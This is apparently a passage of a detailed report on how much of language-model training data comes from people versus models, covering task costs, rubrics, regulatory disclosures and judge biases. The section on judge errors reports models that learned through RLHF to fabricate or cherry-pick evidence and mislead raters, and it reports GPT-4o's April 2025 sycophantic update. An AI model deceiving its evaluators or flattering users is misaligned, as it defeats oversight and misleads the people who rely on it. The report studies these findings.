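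The cost of compute affects how much better an expensive task has to be than a cheap one. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget for tasks and compute together, and can buy tasks for either $100 or $2,000. With $2,400 of compute per task, the total is $2,500 for a cheap task and $4,400 for an expensive one. The expensive task is worth buying if it improves the model at least 1.8 times as much as the cheap one. The table repeats this calculation for lower compute costs.

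| Compute per task over five runs | Basis | Improvement needed from a $2,000 task, relative to a $100 one |
|---|---|---|
| $7 | DeepSeek's reported cost | 19 times |
| $600 | Mechanize's estimate with 16 attempts | 3.7 times |
| $2,400 | Mechanize's estimate | 1.8 times |

Mechanize is therefore right that expensive compute makes good tasks easier to justify. But it hasn't shown that a $2,000 task improves a model 1.8 times as much as a $100 one, and it offers no measurements. Price is also a poor guide to quality, since an exclusive deal alone can multiply the price by four or five. A faulty task wastes compute whatever its price, so the strongest case is for paying to check tasks thoroughly, which may or may not require an expensive expert.

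Erdil and colleagues predicted in August 2025 that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. By early 2026 the usual price was still $200 to $2,000, although the forecast period had several months left. They also expected developers to move away from mass-produced tasks, but these remain important in coding.

### Tasks that models write

Coding tasks are the easiest to produce automatically because programs can check them. According to SemiAnalysis, the makers of SWE-rebench, a collection of such tasks, started with 450,000 code changes from 30,000 public projects. They first kept only changes that fixed a described problem and came with tests. A language model then worked out how to install each project, and a program ran the tests before and after the original programmer's fix. The program accepted a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, every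 failing test passed after it, and nothing else broke. This left 21,336 tasks, or 4.7% of the changes.

Another method, SWE-smith, produces more tasks by adding bugs to working code. A model can write a subtle error, or a program can swap the branches of a condition. A bug counts as a task if it makes at least one existing test fail. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. SemiAnalysis thinks other leading developers probably combine both methods.

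Models can also write the tests. DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test cases for 7,655 competition problems whose official tests were secret. It discarded cases that known correct solutions failed, then selected ones that exposed flaws in known incorrect solutions. People contribute a great deal to all these pipelines, mostly without knowing it. Programmers wrote the original code, fixes and tests for their own reasons, and the AI developer pays nobody for a new judgment.

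Rubrics are harder to automate because no program can check whether a criterion is right. In January 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote that people still wrote most rubrics and that developers preferred human-made data, although some companies were trying to have models write rubrics. Research since then has found mixed results on the quality of model-written rubrics.

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-weight model with rubrics written by other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini. With only 1,000 to 3,000 examples, it did better on research tasks and expert-level questions than models trained by other methods on at least ten times as much data. The survey of rubrics mentions QuRL, a system that builds a rubric for each question from web pages. In both cases models write the criteria but can draw on expert knowledge that people have already published.

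Mehta and colleagues cite a less favourable result from RubricBench, another 2026 study. With the same judge, rubrics written by people led to accuracy about 27 points higher than rubrics written by models. Adding more human-written rubrics kept helping, while adding more model-written ones helped less and less.

This seems to conflict with the medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, in which the differences after training were small. In a related test, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without seeing a reference answer led to a HealthBench score of 34.2%, compared with 34.8% for physicians' rubrics. Rubrics from weaker models led to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%. One explanation is that RubricBench measures whether a rubric leads to the right verdict, while training averages over thousands of verdicts and can work despite many mistakes if they don't all point the same way. Another is that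 GPT-4o already knew enough medicine to write useful criteria for these questions. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect model-written rubrics to work for tasks at the limit of what models can do, where a model may not know what a good answer contains.

Much of the paid human work now takes place at that limit. Josh Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers for an article on Mercor's contractors in The Verge and New York Magazine, which 凤凰网 published in translation and Almost Social (2026) quotes in English. Some workers write rubrics, and others grade those rubrics. Some write ideal answers, or explain step by step how they reached them. Developers sometimes want only tasks that their models fail, known as "stumpers", which contractors find surprisingly hard to invent.

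The most elaborate projects simulate whole companies. Mercor puts lawyers, consultants, bankers or human resources managers into teams and gives them email accounts, calendars and a chat program. 凤凰网 reports that each team role-plays a business problem, such as whether a mining company should move into data centres, and produces a hundred or more documents. A second team then uses the documents to write tasks that a model fails, along with rubrics and ideal answers. One team is called "Management Consulting World No. 133", which suggests that there are many.

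Simpler work continues too. Horgan's *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026) quotes a November 2026 recruiting email for Mercor that offers generalists work writing prompts and reference answers and grading models' output. Spending appears to be rising. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported in August that Mercor was paying its contractors more than $4 million a day, up from an average of about $2.3 million in the first half of the year. Model-written tasks have evidently not yet reduced demand for human-written ones.

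Models probably write more of these "human" tasks than developers intend. A retail expert told Dzieza that Mercor had cut the time allowed for each stumper from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. At $45 an hour plus the vendor's margin, that would reduce the cost of a task from about $540 to $240. To keep up, she turned off the software monitoring her work and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her prompt so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-written and, if so, had it make the prompt sound more human.

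## What do developers disclose about human and machine data?

Few developers publish both the number of judgments they buy from people and the number they generate with models. The most detailed figures come from technical reports on open models, whose weights anyone can download. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose weights are private, the main sources are short summaries required by law. In these, each company confirms that it uses both human and synthetic data but gives no amounts for either.

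### Quantities in technical reports

In June 2024, NVIDIA reported that models had generated over 98% of the demonstrations and preference data it used to train Nemotron-4 340B after pretraining. People supplied about 20,000 examples, half of them demonstrations and half preference labels. If that was less than 2%, the total was more than a million. But the human preference labels had a disproportionate influence, because NVIDIA used them to train a reward model that filtered and ranked the synthetic data.

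Meta's report on Llama 3, published a month later, is harder to interpret. Meta used more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples as demonstrations. It still collected preference labels from people, but reported only percentages by topic, not a total. A year earlier, it had reported using 27,540 human demonstrations and more than one million human comparisons for Llama 2.

Synthetic text also became common in pretraining. Alibaba reported in May 2025 that it had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, including "trillions" that earlier Qwen models generated. Moonshot AI used a model to rephrase existing text about general knowledge and maths for Kimi K2, which it trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Z.ai reported a total of 23 trillion tokens for GLM-4.5.

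Later stages of training also changed. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 600,000 reasoning demonstrations written by an earlier version of the model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, created preference pairs for Olmo 3 in November 2025 by taking the preferred answer from a large Qwen model and the rejected answer from a tiny one. The researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was usually better, so neither a person nor a machine judge had to compare the two.

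The table puts these figures next to those for earlier models and for two NVIDIA models from 2026.

| Data | Date | Model | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion tokens | No human and synthetic split |
| Pretraining text | May 2025 | Qwen3 | 36 trillion tokens | "Trillions" synthetic |
| Pretraining text | Jun 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20 trillion tokens | About 9.3 trillion are web text, part of it synthetic |
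| Pretraining text | Oct 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Super, Indian-language stage | 100 billion tokens | 10 billion in Indian languages, part of it synthetic |
| Demonstrations | Mar 2022 | InstructGPT | About 13,000 | People |
| Demonstrations | Jul 2023 | Llama 2 | 27,540 | People |
| Demonstrations | Jun 2024 | Nemotron-4 340B | About 10,000 | People (the rest are synthetic) |
| Demonstrations | Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Over 2.7 million | Models (coding only) |
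| Demonstrations | Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | About 600,000 | Models (reasoning only) |
| Preference labels | Mar 2022 | InstructGPT | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | People |
| Preference labels | Dec 2022 | Constitutional AI | 318,127 | 135,296 from people, 182,831 from a model |
| Preference labels | Jul 2023 | Llama 2 | Over 1 million | People |
| Preference labels | Jun 2024 | Nemotron-4 340B | About 10,000 | People (the rest are synthetic) |
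| Preference labels | Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, helpfulness | 66,000 pairs | A model |

The growth of synthetic data is clearest for demonstrations. In 2022 and 2023, developers reported tens of thousands of demonstrations from people, and by 2024 they reported hundreds of thousands or millions from models. The trend in preference labels is less certain, because Meta stopped publishing its total and the other developers started from very different budgets. Open developers may also be unrepresentative. A company with less money for data vendors has more reason to use model output, and the vendor revenues described earlier show that some developers still bought a great deal of human work in 2026.

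### Why a count of tokens is not enough

NVIDIA publishes unusually detailed reports, but even with its figures it is hard to work out what share of the data humans wrote. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes pretraining in two phases, of 15 trillion and 5 trillion tokens. Web text makes up about 49% of the first phase and 38% of the second, which comes to about 9.25 trillion tokens, or 46% of the total. These percentages combine filtered web pages with synthetic versions of web pages, so readers can't tell how much of that text a model wrote. The other categories are mixed too. NVIDIA added 173 billion tokens of code that programmers had put on GitHub by September 2025, and by then some of them were surely using AI to write it.

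Developers use more synthetic text partly because it can teach a model things it failed to learn from the original text. NVIDIA had a small Qwen model turn facts from Wikipedia articles into questions, then added the questions to the last 100 billion tokens of a test run. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 40% to 50%. The label "synthetic" describes only the last step, in which a model wrote questions from facts that people had written down.

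A developer can also generate far more synthetic data than it uses. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA produced about 2.83 trillion tokens of text in 22 Indian languages, mostly by translating English documents. The training stage that drew on this collection used 100 billion tokens, of which only 10 billion were in Indian languages. Those 10 billion included some natural text, in a proportion that NVIDIA does not state, so the stage used at most about 0.35% of what NVIDIA generated. Comparing the 2.83 trillion tokens with the 20 trillion used for Nemotron 3 Ultra would therefore give a synthetic share that does not match any model's training data.

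For the twelve main languages, NVIDIA used Google's open model Gemma 4 both to translate documents and to judge the translations. Gemma compared each translation with the original and scored it from 0 to 100. NVIDIA kept translations that scored at least 75, and Gemma rewrote the others and checked them again. People reviewed only a sample, to improve the instructions and the checks. NVIDIA acknowledges that a model which both translates and judges may score its own translations too highly. The human review therefore matters a great deal, although it would make up a tiny share of any count of tokens or decisions.

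Distillation trains one model to imitate another, so most of the training signal can come from a machine even if the text is entirely human. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a small model, on 1 trillion tokens this way. A larger model supplied its probabilities for the 128 most likely next tokens at each point, and the small model learned to match them. The loss gave a weight of 0.9 to matching the larger model and 0.1 to predicting the real next token.

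NVIDIA also uses distillation after pretraining. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, it trained more than ten specialist models and used them to guide the main model on every token of its own attempts. If each token counts as a judgment, this stage alone could include more judgments than all the human preference labels ever collected.

The names of training methods can mislead too. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and NVIDIA lists the same method for its newer models. But the files NVIDIA released with Nemotron 3 Ultra include a "GenRM used for RLHF". A GenRM, or generative reward model, is a language model that writes an assessment of an answer before scoring it. A method can therefore have "human feedback" in its name even when a model judged the outputs and people, at most, provided judgments used to train that model.

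### What the EU template covers

The European Union's AI Act has required developers to disclose some of this information since August 2025. Article 53(1)(d) requires the developer of any general-purpose model on the EU market, including open models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. The summary must cover every stage of training, from pretraining to the final adjustments.

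The boiler letters show how the template sorts training signals:

- If the tenant clicks thumbs-up on a draft, the click is user data (section 2.4).
- If a machine judge picks the better draft, its choice is synthetic data, which the template defines to include AI feedback (section 2.5).
- If a contractor picks the better draft, the choice belongs under "other sources", along with any other data that people label for the developer (section 2.6).
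- If a program counts the words, no section clearly applies.

For synthetic data, a developer has to state whether it used any, in which media (text, images and so on), and which models produced it. For other sources, it ticks yes or no and adds a description. It does not have to give an amount for either. It reports size only for each medium as a whole, and for text the choices are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The Commission says the template does not require "the exact mix and composition of data sources".

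The section on synthetic data also leaves out much machine judgment. It covers training on the outputs of another AI model, so a model's own attempts in reinforcement learning don't seem to qualify. Under the template, DeepSeek could apparently leave out all of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's millions of attempts, although it would have to describe where the questions and answer keys came from. The section also excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich data, so a developer that used a model to discard half of its pretraining text for poor quality would not have to report that model there.

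These gaps make sense because the Commission wanted the law to help people exercise their rights, above all copyright holders and people whose personal data developers had collected. The ratio of human to machine preference labels would do little to help a novelist find out whether a company copied her books.

### Three legal summaries

The table compares filings from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI filed the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and Google filed the *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026).

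| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Pro family |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the EU market | 3 September 2026 | 23 July 2026 | November 2025 |
| Date of summary | 2 September 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 2 July 2026 |
| Amount of text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Models that made synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and internal and third-party models | Unnamed language, vision and speech models, including unreleased Anthropic models | Gemini 3 models, and possibly internal ones |
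| Preference data | No mention | "Preference data" | "Human-preference data" |
| Data from staff or contractors | From OpenAI, its vendors and "experienced professionals" | From employees' use of internal models | From Google's workforce |
| Data from users | ChatGPT and Codex | Feedback, and chats and coding sessions that users agree to share | Chats with Gemini |

OpenAI gives the most information about which models made the synthetic data. It trained GPT-6 Astra partly on outputs from its previous generation of public models. It also used specialised models, including some from other companies, to generate examples for subjects and languages where training data is scarce. OpenAI lists instruction following, reasoning, coding, safety and evaluation among the uses of this data. It doesn't mention preference labels, reward models or rubrics, although the contractors in Project Lily, described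 earlier, rate ChatGPT's replies for the company.

It describes human work in one short passage, where OpenAI writes that it "worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real-world knowledge work". This fits the market for expert tasks, but the passage doesn't give the number of professionals. The passage also appears word for word in the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), a model that OpenAI released nine months before Astra. The summaries therefore don't show whether OpenAI's use of experts changed between the two models. Their sections on synthetic data differ only in the source models they name, which for GPT-5.2 are GPT-5, the o-series and the GPT-4 family.

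OpenAI ticks "no" when asked whether it trained Astra on users' interactions with "the AI model", but "yes" for interactions with its other products and services, which it says include ChatGPT and Codex. Perhaps it takes the first question to mean Astra itself, which had no public users before its release. Either way, the answers don't show whether thumbs-up clicks were part of the training.

Anthropic mentions preference data for Claude Opus 5 but does not say whether people or models produced it. Both are plausible, since the company developed Constitutional AI and also buys human data. Under "other sources", the template's category for data that people label on commission, it lists only "acquired physical texts", which presumably means printed books. People may still have labelled data for the model, since Anthropic could have reported its vendors' work as private datasets from third parties,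 a category it describes as covering "diverse domains and content types". In the field for the names of the models that wrote its synthetic data, Anthropic describes the kinds of models instead.

Google is the only one of the three to state that its preference data came from people. It lists this data alongside demonstrations and reinforcement learning data. However, its summary gives a single description for a whole family of models, from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google names Gemini 3 models as the source of synthetic data for the Gemini 3 family, which could mean that later models learned from earlier ones or that Gemini 3 Pro learned from its own drafts. Google also says it "may use" internal models to generate synthetic data, without saying whether it did.

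### Dates and enforcement

Developers must publish a summary of a model's training data by the day the model goes on the EU market. For models released before 2 August 2025, they have until 2 August 2027. Several large companies missed the release-day deadline. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI and Google released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in 2025 with only brief notes on training data in the models' documentation. In March 2026, Pandit and Gahntz, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, likewise accused large developers of avoiding the requirement. The first version of OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's release and three days before the Commission could start enforcing the rule.

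Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand corrections and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (August 2026, in French) that the Commission had contacted developers who had not published a summary. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one, and then a fine if it still does not answer.

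None of this requires a developer to disclose what share of its data comes from people. A company that fills in every field of the template accurately has complied, even if readers learn little or nothing about the mix of human and machine data.

### California and China

California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, describes it as requiring a "high-level summary" in twelve categories, including whether the developer used synthetic data. Developers must also disclose the types of labels in any labelled dataset and the number of data points, for which a general range is enough. The Act has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

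OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is five short paragraphs long and covers all of the company's systems together. It mentions data that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate" and, in a separate sentence, synthetic data. It gives the size as "trillions of tokens" and does not describe any labels.

China regulates how companies label data rather than what they tell the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require developers that label data to write clear labelling rules, train their annotators, assess the quality of the labels and check a sample for accuracy. If regulators ask, a company must explain the sources, size and types of its training data and its labelling rules. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service.

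A technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee added detail in February 2024. Under it, developers should test annotators before they start, give them enough time for each task, and not let the same person both label and review within one task. People should check a sample from every batch of labels meant to make a model useful, and discard the batch if they find illegal content. A reviewer should approve every safety label. National standards on the same subjects followed in November 2025. They are formally voluntary, but companies use them to prepare the safety assessments they file before launching a public service.

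The Chinese rules come closest to protecting a human role, because they require people to check labels. But they don't set a minimum share of labels that people must make, and outsiders get no figures from them. A company could comply with a small team of reviewers and a very large number of machine labels.

### How good are the disclosures?

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the EU summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its method. The lab gives each summary one grade for transparency, based on how fully and clearly it answers the template, and another for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights.

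The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), dated 7 August, evaluates 38 of the 39 summaries its researchers had found. They thought another 20 models needed one. They gave most summaries a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. They also had trouble finding the summaries, and OpenAI's were on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with its models' documentation. No developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for the top 10% of domains. The researchers also criticised vague language, including in the answers about synthetic data.

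By early December, the group's list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had grown to 80 summaries, with 46 more thought to be missing. The summary for GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5's has a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro's has a C+ and a C. NVIDIA's summary for the Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models has a B and a C+. The highest grades go to small developers of very open models, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. In August the researchers had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. The December list also includes Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

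These grades help compare how seriously developers take the template, but they don't measure disclosure of the human share. A developer could earn an A+ by naming every website and source model without giving the number of preference labels. A developer with a weak summary may still publish a detailed technical report. DeepSeek has a D+ for both grades on V4, yet it published the number of questions in each category of R1's reinforcement learning.

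The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers lead, uses broader criteria. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 the year before to 40 in the December 2025 edition. Five of its indicators directly concern the human share: who produces new human data, what instructions they receive, how the developer treats them, which models produce synthetic data, and what the synthetic data is for. A company could meet all five without publishing an amount. Orr notes that the index found training data composition to be among the most opaque parts of AI development.

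### What can readers infer about the mix?

The legal summaries establish that all three companies train on synthetic data and that each uses its own models to make it. They also establish that OpenAI and Google use data that people produce for them, and that Claude Opus 5 learned from preference data of some kind. Otherwise, the summaries are consistent with almost any human share of the training data. If GPT-6 Astra learned from 12 trillion tokens of text, for instance, the synthetic part could be 100 billion or 8 trillion tokens, and the answers in its summary would be the same.

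Comparing one developer's summaries over time doesn't help much either, as OpenAI's two show. Figures from open models can't safely be applied to other developers' models. A result such as NVIDIA's 98% in 2024 shows that a developer can train a good model with very few human labels, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic does so. Their reported spending on human data suggests that they still find it worth paying for.

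Developers have a reasonable argument for keeping the mix secret. Finding a good mix takes many expensive experiments. A company that learned its rival had cut human preference labels from 30% of the total to 2% without making its model worse could copy the change and skip the experiments. Exact figures might also reveal which professions a developer was hiring from, and therefore which products it planned. Some developers build their own tasks partly to avoid revealing such details to vendors. The Commission accepted a version of the argument when it chose to protect the "precise manner" in which companies curate data and train models. xAI sued to overturn California's law. According to Orr, it argued that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to reveal trade secrets and the First Amendment by compelling speech. A federal court denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is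 appealing.

The argument for secrecy is much stronger for a detailed recipe than for a rough total. Learning that people made between 1% and 10% of a rival's preference labels is of limited use without knowing which labels, on which prompts and at what stage. NVIDIA publishes data and training recipes and still competes, although it is unusual in that it earns money when other companies buy its chips to train models. Developers could also report with a year's delay, or give the figures to the AI Office in confidence.

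Broad bands would protect secrets, but bands for raw counts can obscure the human share. Suppose the developer in the invented run reported between 100,000 and 1 million human comparisons, and between 1 million and 10 million AI comparisons. The human share could then be anything from 1% to 50%. If the template instead had bands for the share itself, such as under 1%, 1% to 10%, 10% to 50% and over 50%, the developer would tick the second band, since people made 2% of the comparisons. This would show the human role more precisely while revealing less about the size of the developer's operation.

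The table lists fields that would make the three measures of human share possible to estimate, with the invented run's answers.

| Added field | Answer for the invented run | Measure it would inform |
|---|---|---|
| Share of preference labels from people | 1% to 10% | Count |
| Share of rewards in reinforcement learning from people, reward models, machine judges and programs | All from machine judges | Count |
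| Human share of spending on judgment | Over 50% | Spending |
| Share of rubrics, tests and answer keys that people wrote | Over 50% | Authority |
| Number of machine decisions that people audited, and how often they disagreed | 5,000 and the rate of disagreement | Authority |
| Year in which people made the labels | 2026 | Count and authority |

The audit field would be the most useful, because it would show whether people check the machine judges and what they find. The year matters because a developer can reuse old labels for a new model. Developers would still be answering from their own records, which can be wrong if a contractor passed off a chatbot's work as human.

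Even good figures on authority would be incomplete. Orr argues that a list of what a dataset contains can't explain why its makers chose it, and that developers tend to describe messy decisions afterwards as an orderly process. A statement that people wrote 100% of the rubrics has the same limits. To judge how much control those people had, readers would also need the instructions they worked under and some record of who settled disagreements. Developers could already publish this information. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that every section of the template has room for additional information, but OpenAI wrote "N/A" in most of those boxes for GPT-6 Astra, including those for synthetic data and human-made data.

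## What errors do human and machine judges make?

When a person audits a machine judge and the two disagree, either could be wrong. To compare them fairly, it helps to separate random mistakes, which training can largely average out, from biases, which push judgments in one direction. For example, if raters tend to pick the more confident of two letters about a boiler, the reward model gives confident letters higher scores, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to sound confident whether or not it is right.

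### Disagreement, haste and persuasion

Raters often disagree, as Lee and colleagues found with summaries. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used 1,000 questions about whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each question had answers from 100 people, and at least 80 gave the same answer on only 179 of the questions. The questions come from a dataset for studying disagreement, so ordinary questions would probably produce more agreement.

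Some of this disagreement is legitimate, but people also disagree about matters of fact. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), students judged whether programs worked. Every program either passed its full set of tests or failed, yet different raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Wen and colleagues attribute some human errors to "cognitive overload". Overloaded raters take shortcuts and miss subtle errors, and earlier studies found that they approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Fatigue would plausibly make this worse over a long shift, but Wen and colleagues tested time pressure, not fatigue.

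The experiment also tested whether training makes raters' mistakes more common. Wen and colleagues trained small models that answered questions about long passages or wrote programs, using rewards that imitated human approval. The rewards came from reward models trained on people's judgments for the passages, and from a few simple tests for the programs, because raters in a pilot had mostly relied on such tests. People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a question about a passage and ten for a program.

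| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate, before → after training | Wrong answers that raters approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot comparisons | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Raters approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 points more often, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. In the first row, raters were less accurate than chance after the model was trained. Although nobody had asked them to mislead anyone, the models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to write programs that were harder to read. This reward hacking worked on people as well as on the automatic grader.

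The raters had only three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly 15 minutes to read. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key, which shows that people can judge these questions reliably when they have enough time. Still, vendors do put contractors under time pressure, and expert work can be hard to check even without it. A generalist with an entire afternoon might miss a wrong dose in a medical answer. The models in the experiment were also small and are now old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

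### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with far more raters. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

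OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that the update weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, partly by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Those clicks can favour agreeable replies. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

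Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. A small trial suggested that users liked the new version, but some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later described this as "the wrong call".

A user who clicks thumbs-up judges one reply, often about their own life, while the testers knew OpenAI's written standard and judged the model's whole manner. A handful of testers noticed something that a much larger number of users either did not notice or did not mind. A high share of human judgments by count would not have protected against this, because the users' clicks were human judgments too.

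### Position, length and self-preference

Machine judges can also choose an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. The easiest bias to measure is a preference for the answer in a particular position, first or second. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports a test in which four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, with no ties allowed. Swapping the order changed the winner in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge, gpt-oss-120b, and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Random choices would change the winner in 50% of pairs. Some of the summaries may have been so close in quality that the choice hardly mattered, but a reward model trained on the labels would still have learned from them.

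*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on chat answers and measured how far each one's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Newer models do not always have a smaller gap, since it was 8.3 points for GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and 4.5 for GPT-4o, from 2024.

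Asking a judge the same question again doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the test, yet both were more than 12 points away from 50%. Averaging the scores from both orders removes most of the bias.

Machine judges' reputation for favouring long answers may be out of date. According to Norman and colleagues, studies from 2023 reported large effects, but in their own test the correlation between length and verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. It was 0.003 even for GPT-4o, an older model, so the difference may be due more to how they measured length bias than to newer models. People have this bias too. The raters in Lee and colleagues' study preferred longer summaries.

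How well a machine judge agrees with people also depends on how agreement is measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the same winner as people in 85% of the chat comparisons, but it scored only 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With only two balanced options, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Part of the difference seems to come from cases where people called a tie, which the 85% leaves out and the kappa apparently includes. This suggests that machine judges are better at picking a winner than at recognising a tie.

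A judge can also agree with people's preferences without knowing which answer is correct. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one is right, GPT-4o chose correctly 67% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96%. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on the chat comparisons but twentieth on JudgeBench. A weak machine judge, like a hurried person, can prefer the better-looking answer without being able to tell whether it is true. The best machine judges have become much better at identifying correct answers, at least on questions with known answers.

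Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, is harder to measure. As *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model may rate its own text highly simply because the text is better. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using exam questions with known answers. Each of 39 models answered the questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. Nine judge models then marked the written answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key, and the multiple-choice results showed how good each model was.

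In one case, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from a large Llama model. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model was clearly better, with 51% correct against 41%. The bias also extended beyond a judge's own family. Goel and colleagues measured how similar two models' mistakes were, after allowing for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

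similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

For example, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so their chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

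Model judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and marks, depending on the judge. The correlation tended to be lower for larger judges. The judges were all open models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently. Human recruiters show a comparable bias toward candidates whose skills resemble their own.

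A model also tends to improve less when the judge labelling its training data makes similar mistakes. In 180 training runs, Goel and colleagues had small models label data for larger ones. The larger models improved more when their mistakes differed from those of the model that labelled their data.

### Why more judges may not help

A developer might try to cancel out individual biases by having several models vote. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as this many independent judges:

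n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2. The table also includes results from *SynthAVE* (2026), which used machine judges to check labels for online shopping, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026).

| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| 21 judge set-ups (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
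| 9 models from 7 families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 10 set-ups of 5 small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 6 leading and 5 small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

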